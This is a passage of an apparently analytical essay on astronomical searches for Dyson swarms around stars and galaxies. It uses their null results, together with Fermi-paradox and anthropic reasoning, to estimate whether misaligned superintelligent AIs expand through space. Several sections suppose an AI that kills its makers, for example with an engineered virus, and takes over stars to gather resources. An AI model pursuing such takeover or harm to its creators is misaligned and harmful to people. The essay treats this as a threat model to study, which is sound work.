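|---|---|---|---|
| 150 K | 1.7% | 24% | 59% |
| 300 K | 1.8% | 21% | 44% |
| 600 K | 2.9% | 34% | 74% |

Huang and colleagues also claim, with 95% confidence, that at most about one in 6,200 nearby galaxies gives off 300-kelvin waste heat equal to 21% or more of the Milky Way's starlight. They use the standard rule that if a sample of N contains no cases, the true rate is probably below 3/N. Here N is about 18,600, the number of galaxies with upper limits below 21%.

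The rule does not work for a sample chosen this way. A galaxy that gave off more than 21% would have a cap above 21%, so it could not be among the 18,600, and the count of zero was guaranteed. About 1,000 galaxies in the sample have higher caps, and roughly 2,800 had already been discarded, some of them because they had the colours that a swarm would produce. The measurements support only a much weaker claim, that about 83% of the original 22,400 galaxies give off less than 21%. Huang and colleagues report that putting the discarded galaxies back hardly changes their bound, but that check has the same flaw.

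Curtis and colleagues object that ignoring natural dust makes the caps artificially low. This seems wrong, because counting all the infrared light as possible waste heat can only raise a cap. Their stronger objection is that the percentages assume every galaxy emits as much starlight as the Milky Way. For a galaxy with a tenth as much, a cap of 2% would really be 20%. Huang and colleagues themselves add that the WISE catalogue can understate the brightness of large nearby galaxies, which would make some caps too low.

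### Fitting a galaxy's whole spectrum

Curtis and colleagues studied far fewer galaxies but had more information about each. Their sample of 129 nearby galaxies ranges from quiet ellipticals to violent mergers, and each galaxy's brightness was measured in up to 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. They fitted a model of stars, gas, dust and an active nucleus to each galaxy's measurements, then repeated the fit with a swarm added to the model. A swarm would dim the starlight and add infrared light, so the second fit had to match both effects.

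A model with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits better, so they compared the two fits with a score that penalizes complexity:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable numbers, n is the number of bands, and L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. Lower scores are better. The swarm adds two adjustable numbers, its covering fraction and its temperature, which raise the score by 2 ln 24 ≈ 6.4. Curtis and colleagues count a detection only if including the swarm still lowers the score by more than 8, which requires making the data about 1,300 times more likely.

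They tested the method on artificial signals. For each galaxy, they made eleven versions of the data, 1,419 in total, with swarms at 300 kelvin that captured between 0 and 50% of the starlight. The covering fractions they recovered were close to the true ones, though about 8% too low on average. In ellipticals, they detected 15% of the swarms that captured 3% of the light, half of those that captured 4 to 5%, and all of those that captured 25%. In spirals, they detected only a fifth of the swarms that captured 15%, and half of those that captured about 20%. Swarms are easier to detect in old ellipticals because these galaxies contain little dust, and most of their natural infrared light comes from ageing stars at a low and predictable level. Spirals have much more dust, and the amount varies.

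In the real data, including a swarm worsened the score for all 129 galaxies. Markarian 273, a pair of merging galaxies full of warm dust, came closest to an improvement.

The fits also give an upper limit on the share of each galaxy's starlight that a swarm could be capturing. Among the 29 ellipticals and similar galaxies without a dominant active nucleus, the median limit is 0.3%. About half of all 129 galaxies have limits of 5% or less, but a few whose active nuclei are hidden behind dust have limits of 50 to 70%. A limit can be lower than the detection threshold because setting a limit requires less evidence than claiming a detection. A swarm that captured 2% of an elliptical's light would usually go undetected, but it would still push that galaxy's upper limit above 2%.

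The artificial signals show how often the search would have detected a swarm, so the lack of detections can be used to limit how common swarms are among galaxies in general. If the method recovers N of the 129 artificial swarms at a given covering fraction, the share of galaxies with such swarms is below 1 − 0.05^(1/N), with 95% confidence.

| Share of starlight captured | Artificial swarms recovered | Share of galaxies that could have such swarms |
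|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | Below 14.6% |
| 10% | 28 | Below 10.1% |
| 25% | 112 | Below 2.6% |

These bounds avoid the circularity in the bound from Huang and colleagues. They apply only to galaxies like those in the sample and to swarms near 300 kelvin, a favourable temperature for detection. When Curtis and colleagues repeated the test on 15 galaxies with swarms at 100 and 600 kelvin, they could still detect most of the swarms in ellipticals once the swarms captured 5 to 10% of the light. In spirals and irregular galaxies, they detected 80% of the 300-kelvin swarms at a covering fraction of 25%, but almost none of the colder or hotter ones until the fraction approached 50%. Cold swarms resemble ordinary interstellar dust, and hot ones resemble starlight or the dust around an active nucleus. A swarm below about 25 kelvin would emit outside all the bands they used, so they claim no limits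 for swarms colder than 100 kelvin.

Galaxies with active nuclei are the hardest to interpret. In M77, a nearby spiral with a dust-covered nucleus, a fit that allows a swarm has it absorbing 18% of the starlight and radiating at about 480 kelvin. A fit without a swarm explains the same infrared light with a very dusty nucleus, and neither fit scores clearly better. Machines that had spread through the galaxy should give off heat wherever there are stars, not mainly at the centre. When Curtis and colleagues cut out the centre and fitted the rest, the covering fraction fell to 10%, less than two standard deviations from zero. Some light from the nucleus had also leaked into the area they fitted.

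Astronomers who don't consider swarms could mistake one for something natural. Curtis and colleagues fitted their artificial signals with a standard model that didn't include swarms. When swarms captured half the starlight, elliptical galaxies seemed to have active nuclei up to a thousand times brighter than they did without swarms, and to be forming stars about 25 to 60 times faster. A visible-light spectrum could help expose the mistake, because dust reddens the light from glowing hydrogen and swarms around stars do not. This would be only a hint for a single galaxy but stronger evidence across a large group.

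They plan to extend the search to about 10 million galaxies. A neural network could fit each one in about 0.02 seconds, so the whole set would take a little over two days. But most of those galaxies have fewer measurements. With only the bands available from wide surveys, the method detected about 40% of artificial swarms in ellipticals and 4% in spirals when the swarms captured 15% of the light.

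### Seven stars out of five million

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, looks for swarms around individual stars. In 2024 Suazo and colleagues combined three catalogues covering about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years: Gaia for distances and visible light, the ground-based survey 2MASS for near-infrared light, and WISE for mid-infrared light. The team looked for stars with more light than expected at 12 and 22 micrometres and compared them with models of stars partly covered by swarms.

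They then removed stars that seemed young and so might have dusty discs. The signs of youth included changes in brightness and a red glow from hydrogen, which can mean gas is still falling onto the star. They also removed stars with weak infrared signals and tried to exclude those whose infrared light came from something else nearby. Seven candidates remained, labelled A to G.

All seven are M dwarfs, small red stars that give off at most about 3% as much light as the Sun. Swarms at 100 to 275 kelvin that captured 7 to 17% of the starlight would fit the measurements. Even a swarm that captured 10% of such a dim star's light could collect several million times the power of the sunlight that strikes Earth.

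Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, checked whether the stars were unusual by estimating their masses, sizes, temperatures and chemical compositions, and found ordinary mature M dwarfs. They also included three more stars, H, I and J, whose infrared signals had been too weak to pass the original test. Spectra of A, D, H and J showed no hydrogen glow. Candidate I has a weak one, but so does a comparable ordinary star, and the likely cause is magnetic activity rather than gas falling onto the star.

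The infrared colours resemble those of young stars whose discs are starting to clear, but no other evidence suggests that these stars are young. Collisions between planets can surround an older star with warm dust, but the only M dwarfs known to have discs this bright show the hydrogen glow, which these stars lack. Nothing about the stars themselves therefore explained the infrared light well.

### What the Webb telescope saw

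The infrared light could also have come from dusty background galaxies that WISE could not separate from the stars because its images are too blurred. The blur spans about 6 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) at a wavelength of 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in another *Project Hephaistos* paper, observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope in July and September 2025. They found a background galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. At 5.6 micrometres, each star supplies about 80% of the combined light. At 15 micrometres, D supplies about 2% and E about 10%, and the galaxies supply the rest. A swarm at 180 kelvin would lie within about one Earth–Sun distance of either star. From Earth, it would appear less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, far too small for Webb to separate from the star.

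Spectra confirmed that the galaxies are billions of light years away. The galaxy behind D seems to contain a giant black hole wrapped in hot dust, and the one behind E is forming stars rapidly. When Zackrisson and colleagues could measure a star separately from the galaxy behind it, the star's brightness roughly matched that of a bare M dwarf. This rules out the swarms originally proposed, but much smaller ones remain possible. By a simple calculation, a 180-kelvin swarm that captured half a percent of D's light would raise the star's brightness at 10 micrometres by about 10%, which is no more than the measurement error.

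WISE also recorded about three times as much light from E at 22 micrometres as the Webb spectrum shows, an unexplained difference of about four standard deviations. Zackrisson and colleagues suggest that they might have missed some light from the extended galaxy or subtracted the background inaccurately.

### Which candidates remain

Radio observations had already explained candidate G's infrared light. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) report that an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star supplies most of its apparent light at 12 and 22 micrometres. They then checked the other nine candidates in existing data. They measured the distance between the centre of the infrared light and the star's position in visible light, because the two should coincide if the infrared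 light comes from the star. They also searched deeper images for faint neighbours.

| Star | Distance in light years | Share of starlight a swarm would capture | Evidence that another source is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 8% | Suggestive: a radio source nearby |
| B | 690 | 7% | Strong: a background source that also emits radio waves |
| C | 720 | 14% | Strong: a neighbour 3.6 arcseconds away |
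| D | 690 | 16% | Conclusive: a galaxy in Webb images |
| E | 900 | 8% | Conclusive: a galaxy in Webb images |
| F | 860 | 17% | Marginal |
| G | 820 | 13% | Conclusive: an active galaxy in radio observations |
| H | 880 | 10% | Marginal |
| I | 550 | 15% | None obvious |
| J | 940 | 6% | Marginal |

Of the original seven, only A and F still lack a firm explanation. H, I and J also lack one, but their infrared signals are only about two to three times the noise, and J's excess is so uncertain that it is barely distinguishable from zero. Candidate I is the only one with no sign of a contaminant. That is weak evidence for a swarm, because Ren and colleagues had also found no obvious contamination of D before Webb showed a galaxy right beside it.

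Seven chance alignments would not be surprising among so many stars. Circles with a radius of 3 arcseconds around five million stars cover about 11 square degrees of sky, so roughly two suitable galaxies in every three square degrees would produce all seven original candidates. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate by the astronomer Andrew Blain that galaxies with hot, dusty nuclei are common enough for this. Contamination now appears to explain at least five of the seven candidates, although Suazo and colleagues had expected it to explain only a minority.

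Webb could settle the remaining cases in the same way. Waiting would also help, because a swarm would move across the sky with its star, away from any background galaxy. Candidate A moves one arcsecond in about 11 years. The main obstacle is blurred infrared images, since the recent Hephaistos studies all use Gaia's third data release, whose positions are already far more precise than those from WISE. In *NASA's Webb Telescope Rules Out Two New Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Dorminey, 2026), Korn says that sharper infrared surveys in the 2030s may eventually solve the problem.

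### What the searches could have missed

The table compares the main searches, including the one by Lacki for galaxies hidden behind very cold screens.

| Search | Objects | What it could have detected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues, 2015 | About 100,000 galaxies and other extended objects | Warm swarms that captured more than 50 to 80% of the starlight | Some unusual galaxies, but no established swarm |
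| Lacki, 2016 | About 3 million galaxies | A whole galaxy behind a screen only slightly warmer than the background radiation | None identified |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 19,617 galaxies | Nothing directly, because the method only sets caps | At 300 K, half have caps below 1.8% of the Milky Way's starlight |
| Curtis and colleagues, 2026 | 129 galaxies | At 300 K, half of the swarms that captured 4 to 5% of an elliptical's light or about 20% of a spiral's | None |
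| Project Hephaistos, 2024 to 2026 | About 5 million stars | Swarms like those that fit the candidates, which captured 7 to 17% of the light at 100 to 275 K | Seven candidates, two still without a firm explanation |

The results make it unlikely that many nearby galaxies have warm swarms around a large share of their stars. But the most sensitive searches started from catalogues of objects that are bright in visible or near-infrared light. A galaxy with every star enclosed at 300 kelvin would give off almost no light at those wavelengths, and would probably be missing from the samples of both Huang and Curtis. Hephaistos would also miss a completely enclosed star, since Gaia could not detect it. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might enclose its stars completely. Griffith's survey is better suited to finding this than the more sensitive work that followed, because it selected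 objects by their mid-infrared light.

Swarms that captured only part of a galaxy's light could also escape notice. Curtis and colleagues would have only about an even chance of detecting swarms that captured one-fifth of a spiral galaxy's light, which for a galaxy like the Milky Way is the output of 6 billion Suns. Huang and colleagues would have either given a galaxy with such swarms a high cap or removed it for having suspicious colours. Neither search could detect a domain of a few million Suns.

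A growing domain would not stay that small for long, because it would fill its galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. If filling one took 10 million years and began at a random time in the past 10 billion, we would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching it in progress. Curtis and colleagues therefore expect nearly every galaxy to be either untouched or full, unless the settlers chose to stop early.

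Astronomers also see these galaxies as they were long ago. An AI that began to expand 100 million years ago in a galaxy 280 million light years away would still be invisible from Earth, even if it had since enclosed every star there. The searches that set useful limits on warm swarms cover very little of the universe. Most of the galaxies that Huang and colleagues studied lie within about 390 million light years, a region with about 1/75,000 of the volume that Ord counts as reachable. Lacki's search extended to about 2.3 billion light years for galaxies like the Milky Way, but it covered only very cold screens.

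## What the absence of visible expanding civilizations implies

If misaligned AIs usually expand, and civilizations often build them, some of their territory should be visible from Earth. Nobody has found any, so at least one of these claims is probably false:

1. Other civilizations arose close enough, and long enough ago, for us to see what became of them.
2. Many of them built a misaligned superintelligence.
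3. Such an AI usually expands.
4. Its territory would look different enough from nature for astronomers to have noticed.

Only claim 3 is about how an AI behaves. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a post on LessWrong, treats the absence of visible expanding civilizations as evidence against that claim. It argues that unless humanity is unique, something must limit a civilization before it grows by another five to seven powers of ten, and that this limit is unlikely to be an AI that consumes resources without end.

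A reader of the post asked why its author didn't instead conclude that humanity is alone in its past light cone, the region from which light has had time to reach us. The reader also asked whether an AI that had destroyed its makers would be more likely to expand than a civilization that had survived. If not, the lack of visible expansion is equally good evidence against surviving civilizations.

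### AI as the Great Filter

Other writers think AI causes the silence. Garrett (2024), an astronomer, proposes in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI is the Great Filter. He assumes that civilizations do arise in the Milky Way, and that they develop AI well before they have lasting settlements on other planets, because software improves much faster than spaceflight. In his account, AI then leads to disaster while everyone still lives on one planet. Rival groups might give AI control of weapons and start a nuclear war by accident, or a superintelligence that found its makers a nuisance might release an engineered virus.

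Garrett estimates that a civilization transmits radio signals for a period, L, of 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, about 0.01 × L civilizations, or one to two, are transmitting in the galaxy at any moment. Radio searches could easily miss so few.

But an AI that destroyed its makers and then expanded would itself be visible. Garrett accepts that a machine civilization would be well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. He still takes the lack of galaxy-spanning civilizations as further support for a filter, and in his conclusions the machines perish along with their makers. A nuclear war could destroy both if it came before the machines could maintain themselves. It is much harder to see why a superintelligence that had deliberately killed its makers would die too.

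Garrett's figures also imply that the filter would have to be extremely reliable. The 0.01 is a birth rate of one new civilization per century, or 10 million over the past billion years. If each of them ended with an AI that had a one-in-a-million chance of expanding, we would expect ten expansions, and the chance of none would be about one in 22,000. AI explains the silence only if it nearly always stays local or stops working. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) make the same point about self-destruction in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. Even if 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, most of the puzzle would remain.

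A commenter on the online post *AI x-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* allows one exception, an act that ended the whole universe at once and so killed everyone without any machines having to spread. But humanity would then have to be the first civilization to get this far, which in a very large universe would itself require an implausibly strong filter.

Garrett also recommends settling other planets as protection. That might help against an AI that couldn't leave Earth, but one able to reach other stars could presumably reach Mars too.

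Olson suggested in 2017 that AI should make visible expansion through the universe more likely. Even if advanced species tend to have no worldly ambitions, one of them might carelessly build a superintelligence that gathers resources because they help with almost any goal. He calls such accidents "potentially one of the largest observable phenomena in the universe". If he is right, misaligned AI makes the absence of visible expanding civilizations harder to explain, because a species' lack of ambition wouldn't guarantee that it stays inconspicuous.

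### How much the silence should change our minds

Let N be the expected number of civilizations in view that built a misaligned superintelligence. "In view" means near enough, and long enough ago, that we would see the AI's territory if it had expanded. If these civilizations arose independently, the chance of seeing nothing is e^(−N) if all the AIs expand visibly, and 1 if none do. For someone who starts with even odds, Bayes' theorem makes the probability that they expand

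e^(−N) ÷ (1 + e^(−N)).

| N | Chance of silence if all expand | Probability that all expand, from even odds | Expected share that expand, if every share was equally likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.10 |

The last column is for someone who thinks some AIs might expand and others might not. Its values fall much more slowly. If ten civilizations in view had built an AI and one AI in ten expanded, we would expect to see only one expanding, and we could easily see none by chance.

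However, nobody knows N. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0 or 10, whatever AIs do.

| Possibility | Before | After seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| N = 0, AIs would expand | 25% | 33% |
| N = 0, AIs would stay local | 25% | 33% |
| N = 10, AIs expand | 25% | 0.002% |
| N = 10, AIs stay local | 25% | 33% |

The probability that AIs expand falls only from a half to about a third, because if there were no other civilizations, we would see no expansion whatever AIs would have done. Putting the average, N = 5, into the formula would give 0.7%, which is far too low.

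Replacing the 10 with a million would hardly change the result. If w is the probability that nobody else is in view, and N is otherwise large, the probability of expansion falls from a half to w ÷ (1 + w). The strength of the evidence therefore depends mostly on the prior probability that we are alone.

### How many others there might be

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that people find the absence of visible civilizations puzzling because they put a single best guess into each factor of the Drake equation. In their example, the chance of a civilization per star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4×10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its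 range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

They then applied the same method to the real equation. Recombining published estimates gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Using their own ranges for the scientific uncertainty raised these to 52% and 38%. The mean number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. Most of the spread comes from the rate at which life originates, which they consider uncertain by at least 200 powers of ten.

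De Visscher used most of the same ranges but ruled out extremely low chances of life, on the grounds that theories requiring a universe far larger than the visible one can't be tested. His main case gives only a 0.13% chance that the universe contains no detectable intelligence. When he allowed much lower chances of life, with a median of about 4×10⁻¹⁸ per habitable planet, the figure rose to about 70%. Ruling out such low chances is convenient, but a theory isn't improbable just because it's hard to test.

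| Estimate | Chance that nobody else is in the observable universe | Probability that AIs expand after silence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| De Visscher, main case | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Sandberg and colleagues, published estimates | 10% | 9% |
| Sandberg and colleagues, own ranges | 38% | 28% |
| De Visscher, very rare life | 70% | 41% |

The values in the last column use these chances as w, on the assumption that if other civilizations exist, many of those in view have built an AI. This exaggerates the effect of seeing no expanding civilizations. Infrared searches have covered only a small part of the universe and would miss machines that used little energy.

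Sandberg and colleagues estimate how many civilizations are detectable in the Milky Way at one time, whereas an expanding AI could remain visible long after its makers had gone. If civilizations are detectable for a million years on average, a galaxy with one at any given time has produced about 10,000 in ten billion years. At an average of one detectable civilization per billion galaxies, about one would therefore have arisen across 100,000 galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues' cut-off for being alone in the universe is ten times lower, at one per ten billion galaxies. Their distribution is so wide that moving the cut-off by a factor of ten changes the probability of falling below it by only about a percentage point.

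Sandberg and colleagues also found that the lack of radio signals from nearby stars makes little difference to these estimates. The lack of any settlement in our part of the galaxy raises the chance that we are alone to as much as 99.6% for the Milky Way and 85% for the observable universe. They conclude that the silence mainly shows that life is rare. It is only very weak evidence that civilizations die young or that interstellar travel is impossible, because much less extreme changes in the estimates for the origin of life would explain it equally well.

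This conclusion would no longer hold if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the steps before civilization to less than seven powers of ten. The absence of visible expanding civilizations would then be much better evidence that machines stay local. Discovering that life had started independently on several planets might remove much of that uncertainty.

*Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) argues that civilizations able to travel between galaxies would settle every planet they could reach, as a defence against others who might do the same. It concludes that if such travel is practical, either there is at most about one technological civilization per hundred galaxies like ours, or nobody can reconstruct an intelligent being from digital data. An AI is already software, so only the first possibility could explain the absence of expanding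 AIs.

### Why fast expanders are hard to see

Machines that travel at nearly the speed of light arrive soon after the first light from their launch, but we would have about a billion years to notice machines that set out from a billion light years away at half the speed of light. Observers like us arise only in places that no such AI has reached, because if an AI's machines had already taken the solar system, nobody would be here to look.

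For any given launch date, light has had time to reach us from anywhere within some distance R, and machines travelling at a fraction v of light speed have had time to reach us from anywhere within vR. We could see an AI that hasn't arrived only if it launched from between those two distances, a region that makes up 1 − v³ of the volume within R. In the table, N counts every civilization in our past light cone that built an AI, including any whose machines would already have reached us.

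| Speed, as a share of light speed | Share of places from which we would see the AI before it arrived | Probability that AIs expand after silence, N = 10, taking our existence for granted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 27% | 6% |
| 99% | 3% | 43% |

If we take our existence for granted, seeing no civilizations expanding at 99% of light speed is hardly evidence that few AIs expand. But it isn't obvious that we should take it for granted. A prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. Likewise, the fact that nobody has overrun Earth might be evidence that few AIs expand. If we count it as evidence, the probability in the last column is 0.005% at every speed, as in the earlier calculation.

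*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) outlines the difference between the two main schools of thought on what the absence of visible expanding civilizations implies.

- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) treats humanity as a random draw from the civilizations of its kind that actually exist. It favours theories on which we are typical, however many such civilizations there are.
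- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) favours theories on which observers in exactly our position are more likely to exist at all. In practice this means theories with many civilizations like ours.

Olson combined SIA with a prior that gives equal weight to every power of ten for how often expanders appear. SIA raises the estimate, because a universe that produces many expanders also produces many civilizations at our stage, but the fact that nobody has overrun us lowers it. The chance that at least one expander is visible is then 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed, the same formula as for the share of places above. We should expect to see about seven expanders if they spread at half of light speed and none at 99%, so an empty sky would be surprising only if expansion is slow.

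### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use this effect in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call civilizations "grabby" if they expand at a common speed, visibly change whatever they take, and last until other grabby civilizations displace them, a definition that would include an expanding AI.

The argument starts from the puzzle of why humanity seems to have appeared so early. Suppose life has to pass n very unlikely steps before it produces a civilization. The chance of completing all of them within time T is then proportional to Tⁿ, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so most civilizations should appear far in the future, around small, long-lived stars.

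Hanson and colleagues estimate n, the number of hard steps, from Earth's history. If the steps divide Earth's habitable period of about 5.4 billion years into n + 1 roughly equal parts, n would be about four based on the 1.1 billion years that remain for complex life, and about twelve based on the 0.4 billion years before life first appeared. They use six as a middle value.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that we appeared so early in the universe's history because "grabby" civilizations, which expand rapidly, will soon fill the universe, and civilizations like ours can appear only before then. If our date is typical of when grabby civilizations begin, the paper estimates that they already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume. On this account, we see none because they expand at more than half the speed of light, so most of those close enough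 for us to see would have arrived already. There would be roughly one for every million galaxies, and our descendants might meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

On this model, the sky could look empty even if misaligned AIs usually expand, as long as civilizations are extremely rare. The model makes it unlikely that the galaxy is full of civilizations that stayed at home. We should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in the Milky Way only if fewer than about one in 10,000 civilizations become grabby.

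The deadline is needed only if humanity really is early. If small stars can't support advanced life, most of the future civilizations in the calculation would never arise. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection assumes life must follow a path like Earth's, although many planets seem to be ocean worlds, which would avoid most of the problems of small stars. They also calculate that even if no planet stayed habitable for more than ten billion years, six hard steps would put humanity among roughly the earliest 11%. But being early is surprising only if we should expect to be typical, as SSA implies. SIA weights hypotheses by the number of observers in our position, regardless of how many come later, so it gives no such reason for surprise.

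Ivliev disputes the assumption that grabby civilizations' territory looks different from the rest of space. He argues that if machines can spread quietly, the model still limits how common advanced civilizations are, but an empty sky is weak evidence about whether they expand. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes to this territory might be too subtle for anyone to have noticed yet. In that case, the absence of visible civilizations no longer implies that they expand at high speeds, and astronomers might find long circular borders across the sky.

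They expect expansion mainly because selection favours colonists who spread. This argument, like Hanson's earlier model of the frontier, is less convincing for a single AI with identical, loyal copies.

### What an empty sky implies about survival

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) shows how someone who accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA) should adjust their priors for q, the chance that a civilization at humanity's stage goes on to expand across the universe, and v, the highest practical speed of expansion. They should divide the prior probability of each value of q by q, and that of each value of v by v³, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. This favors low values of q and v, because a universe where few civilizations expand, or where they expand slowly, leaves more room for civilizations like ours.

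If you thought q was equally likely to be 50% or 0.5%, the self-indication assumption (SIA) would make you 99% confident that it was 0.5%. If you thought the top speed was equally likely to be 10% or 90% of light speed, SIA would make you 99.9% confident that it was 10%.

A survey that found no expanders would shift the odds back toward the faster speed. Slow expanders stay visible for a long time before they arrive, so if they were common, we should see many of them. If the survey was certain to detect every expander in our past light cone, finding none would return the two speeds to even odds. If it could detect only a tenth of them, you would still be 88% confident of the slower speed. Olson and Ord don't estimate what fraction of expanders existing observations would have revealed.

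But no survey result changes q in their model. The number of expanders depends on q times the rate at which civilizations like ours appear, and they allow that rate to vary over more than a hundred powers of ten, so an empty sky can always mean that civilizations are rarer than we thought instead of that a smaller share of them expand.

Olson and Ord consider a low q worrying because extinction is one way of failing to expand. They show that SIA raises the estimated risk from every independent hurdle that all civilizations must face. The implication for AI is mixed. If a machine that replaced its makers and then expanded counts as an expanding civilization, as it does in Olson's 2017 paper, then a low q is evidence against such AIs. It raises the likelihood of outcomes that leave nobody to expand, or leave only an AI that stays local.

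Olson and Ord suggest a test based on how fast spacecraft can travel. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny spacecraft to the nearest stars, aims for a fifth of the speed of light. If SIA is right, engineers should run into unexpected difficulties at around that speed, at least for very long missions. If much higher speeds start to look practical, something is wrong with SIA or with the model. Olson and Ord acknowledge that there are reasons to doubt both SIA and its rivals. One reason to doubt SIA appears in their own example, where an assumption about observers makes someone 99.9% sure of an engineering limit before any engineering tests.

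Katja Grace had already used SIA in 2010 to argue that the Great Filter probably lies ahead of us. Compare two universes:

- Early filter. One planet in a trillion produces a civilization like ours, and all of these expand.
- Late filter. One planet in a thousand produces a civilization like ours, and one in a billion of these expands.

Both universes contain one expander per trillion planets, so we would be equally likely to see no expanders in either. But the universe with the late filter has a billion times as many civilizations like ours, so SIA favours it by a factor of a billion.

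An AI that expands would be just as visible as its makers would be if they expanded, so AI can be the filter only if it does not expand. Grace's argument therefore favours disasters that destroy machines too, or AIs that stay local, over AIs that take the galaxy. SIA also changes the answer in the earlier example with N = 0 or 10. If the N = 10 universe has a thousand times as many civilizations like ours, the probability that AIs expand is about 0.1% rather than a third.

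The argument depends heavily on SIA. Without it, the silence gives no reason to prefer a late filter to an early one, and the great uncertainty about the origin of life points to an early one, as Sandberg and colleagues conclude. SIA might also favour theories on which advanced computers run huge numbers of simulations of people like us. If we were in a simulation, the sky we see might be poor evidence of how real AIs behave. And a late filter need not be a catastrophe, because civilizations might survive without spreading.

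Reasoning from typicality has problems of its own. *The Fermi Paradox in the light of the Inflationary and Brane World Cosmologies* (Gato-Rivera, 2004) discusses an argument by the physicist Ken Olum that nearly all observers should belong to huge civilizations. Olum estimates the odds at 100 million to one in favor of our belonging to one, yet apparently we don't. Gato-Rivera replies that we might live inside such a civilization without knowing it. Another possibility is that most large territories belong to machines that aren't observers in the relevant sense, in which case we could infer nothing about them from Olum's argument.

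### Are alien AIs evidence about ours?

Even if we knew that AIs elsewhere stay local, one built on Earth might still expand, depending on why the others stay. If probes always wear out between stars, or distant copies always rebel, an AI from Earth would probably face the same problem. If alien AIs stay because their makers happened to train them towards goals that need few resources, we could infer much less about an AI trained by people.

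Let r be the probability that whatever decides the matter elsewhere also decides it here, and suppose that otherwise we would give even odds. If the silence had reduced the probability that alien AIs expand to a third, and r is 50%, the probability for an AI from Earth would be

0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/2 ≈ 42%.

Even if the silence had made it practically certain that alien AIs stay local, the probability for ours would still be about 25%.

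People who believe that nearly all goals lead to expansion should use a high r, because they think the details of an AI's origin hardly matter. Unless they also believe that civilizations are rare, the absence of visible expanding civilizations is therefore harder for them to explain than for someone who thinks the outcome depends entirely on how developers train the system.

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that we see no other civilizations because exponential growth can't last. It assumes that they have development problems like ours, which an AI might not share. An AI could also fill the galaxy without growing exponentially for long, because expanding at a constant speed would be enough.

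An explanation for the silence also has to cover civilizations that never lost control to a misaligned AI. Suppose ten civilizations close enough for us to see had reached our stage, and five of them lost control to a misaligned AI. The other five might have built AIs that shared their goals, or spread through space without any superintelligence. Even if misaligned AIs stay local, something else would have to explain why the other five didn't expand. If civilizations are rare, that alone could explain the silence, because there would not have been ten close enough to see.
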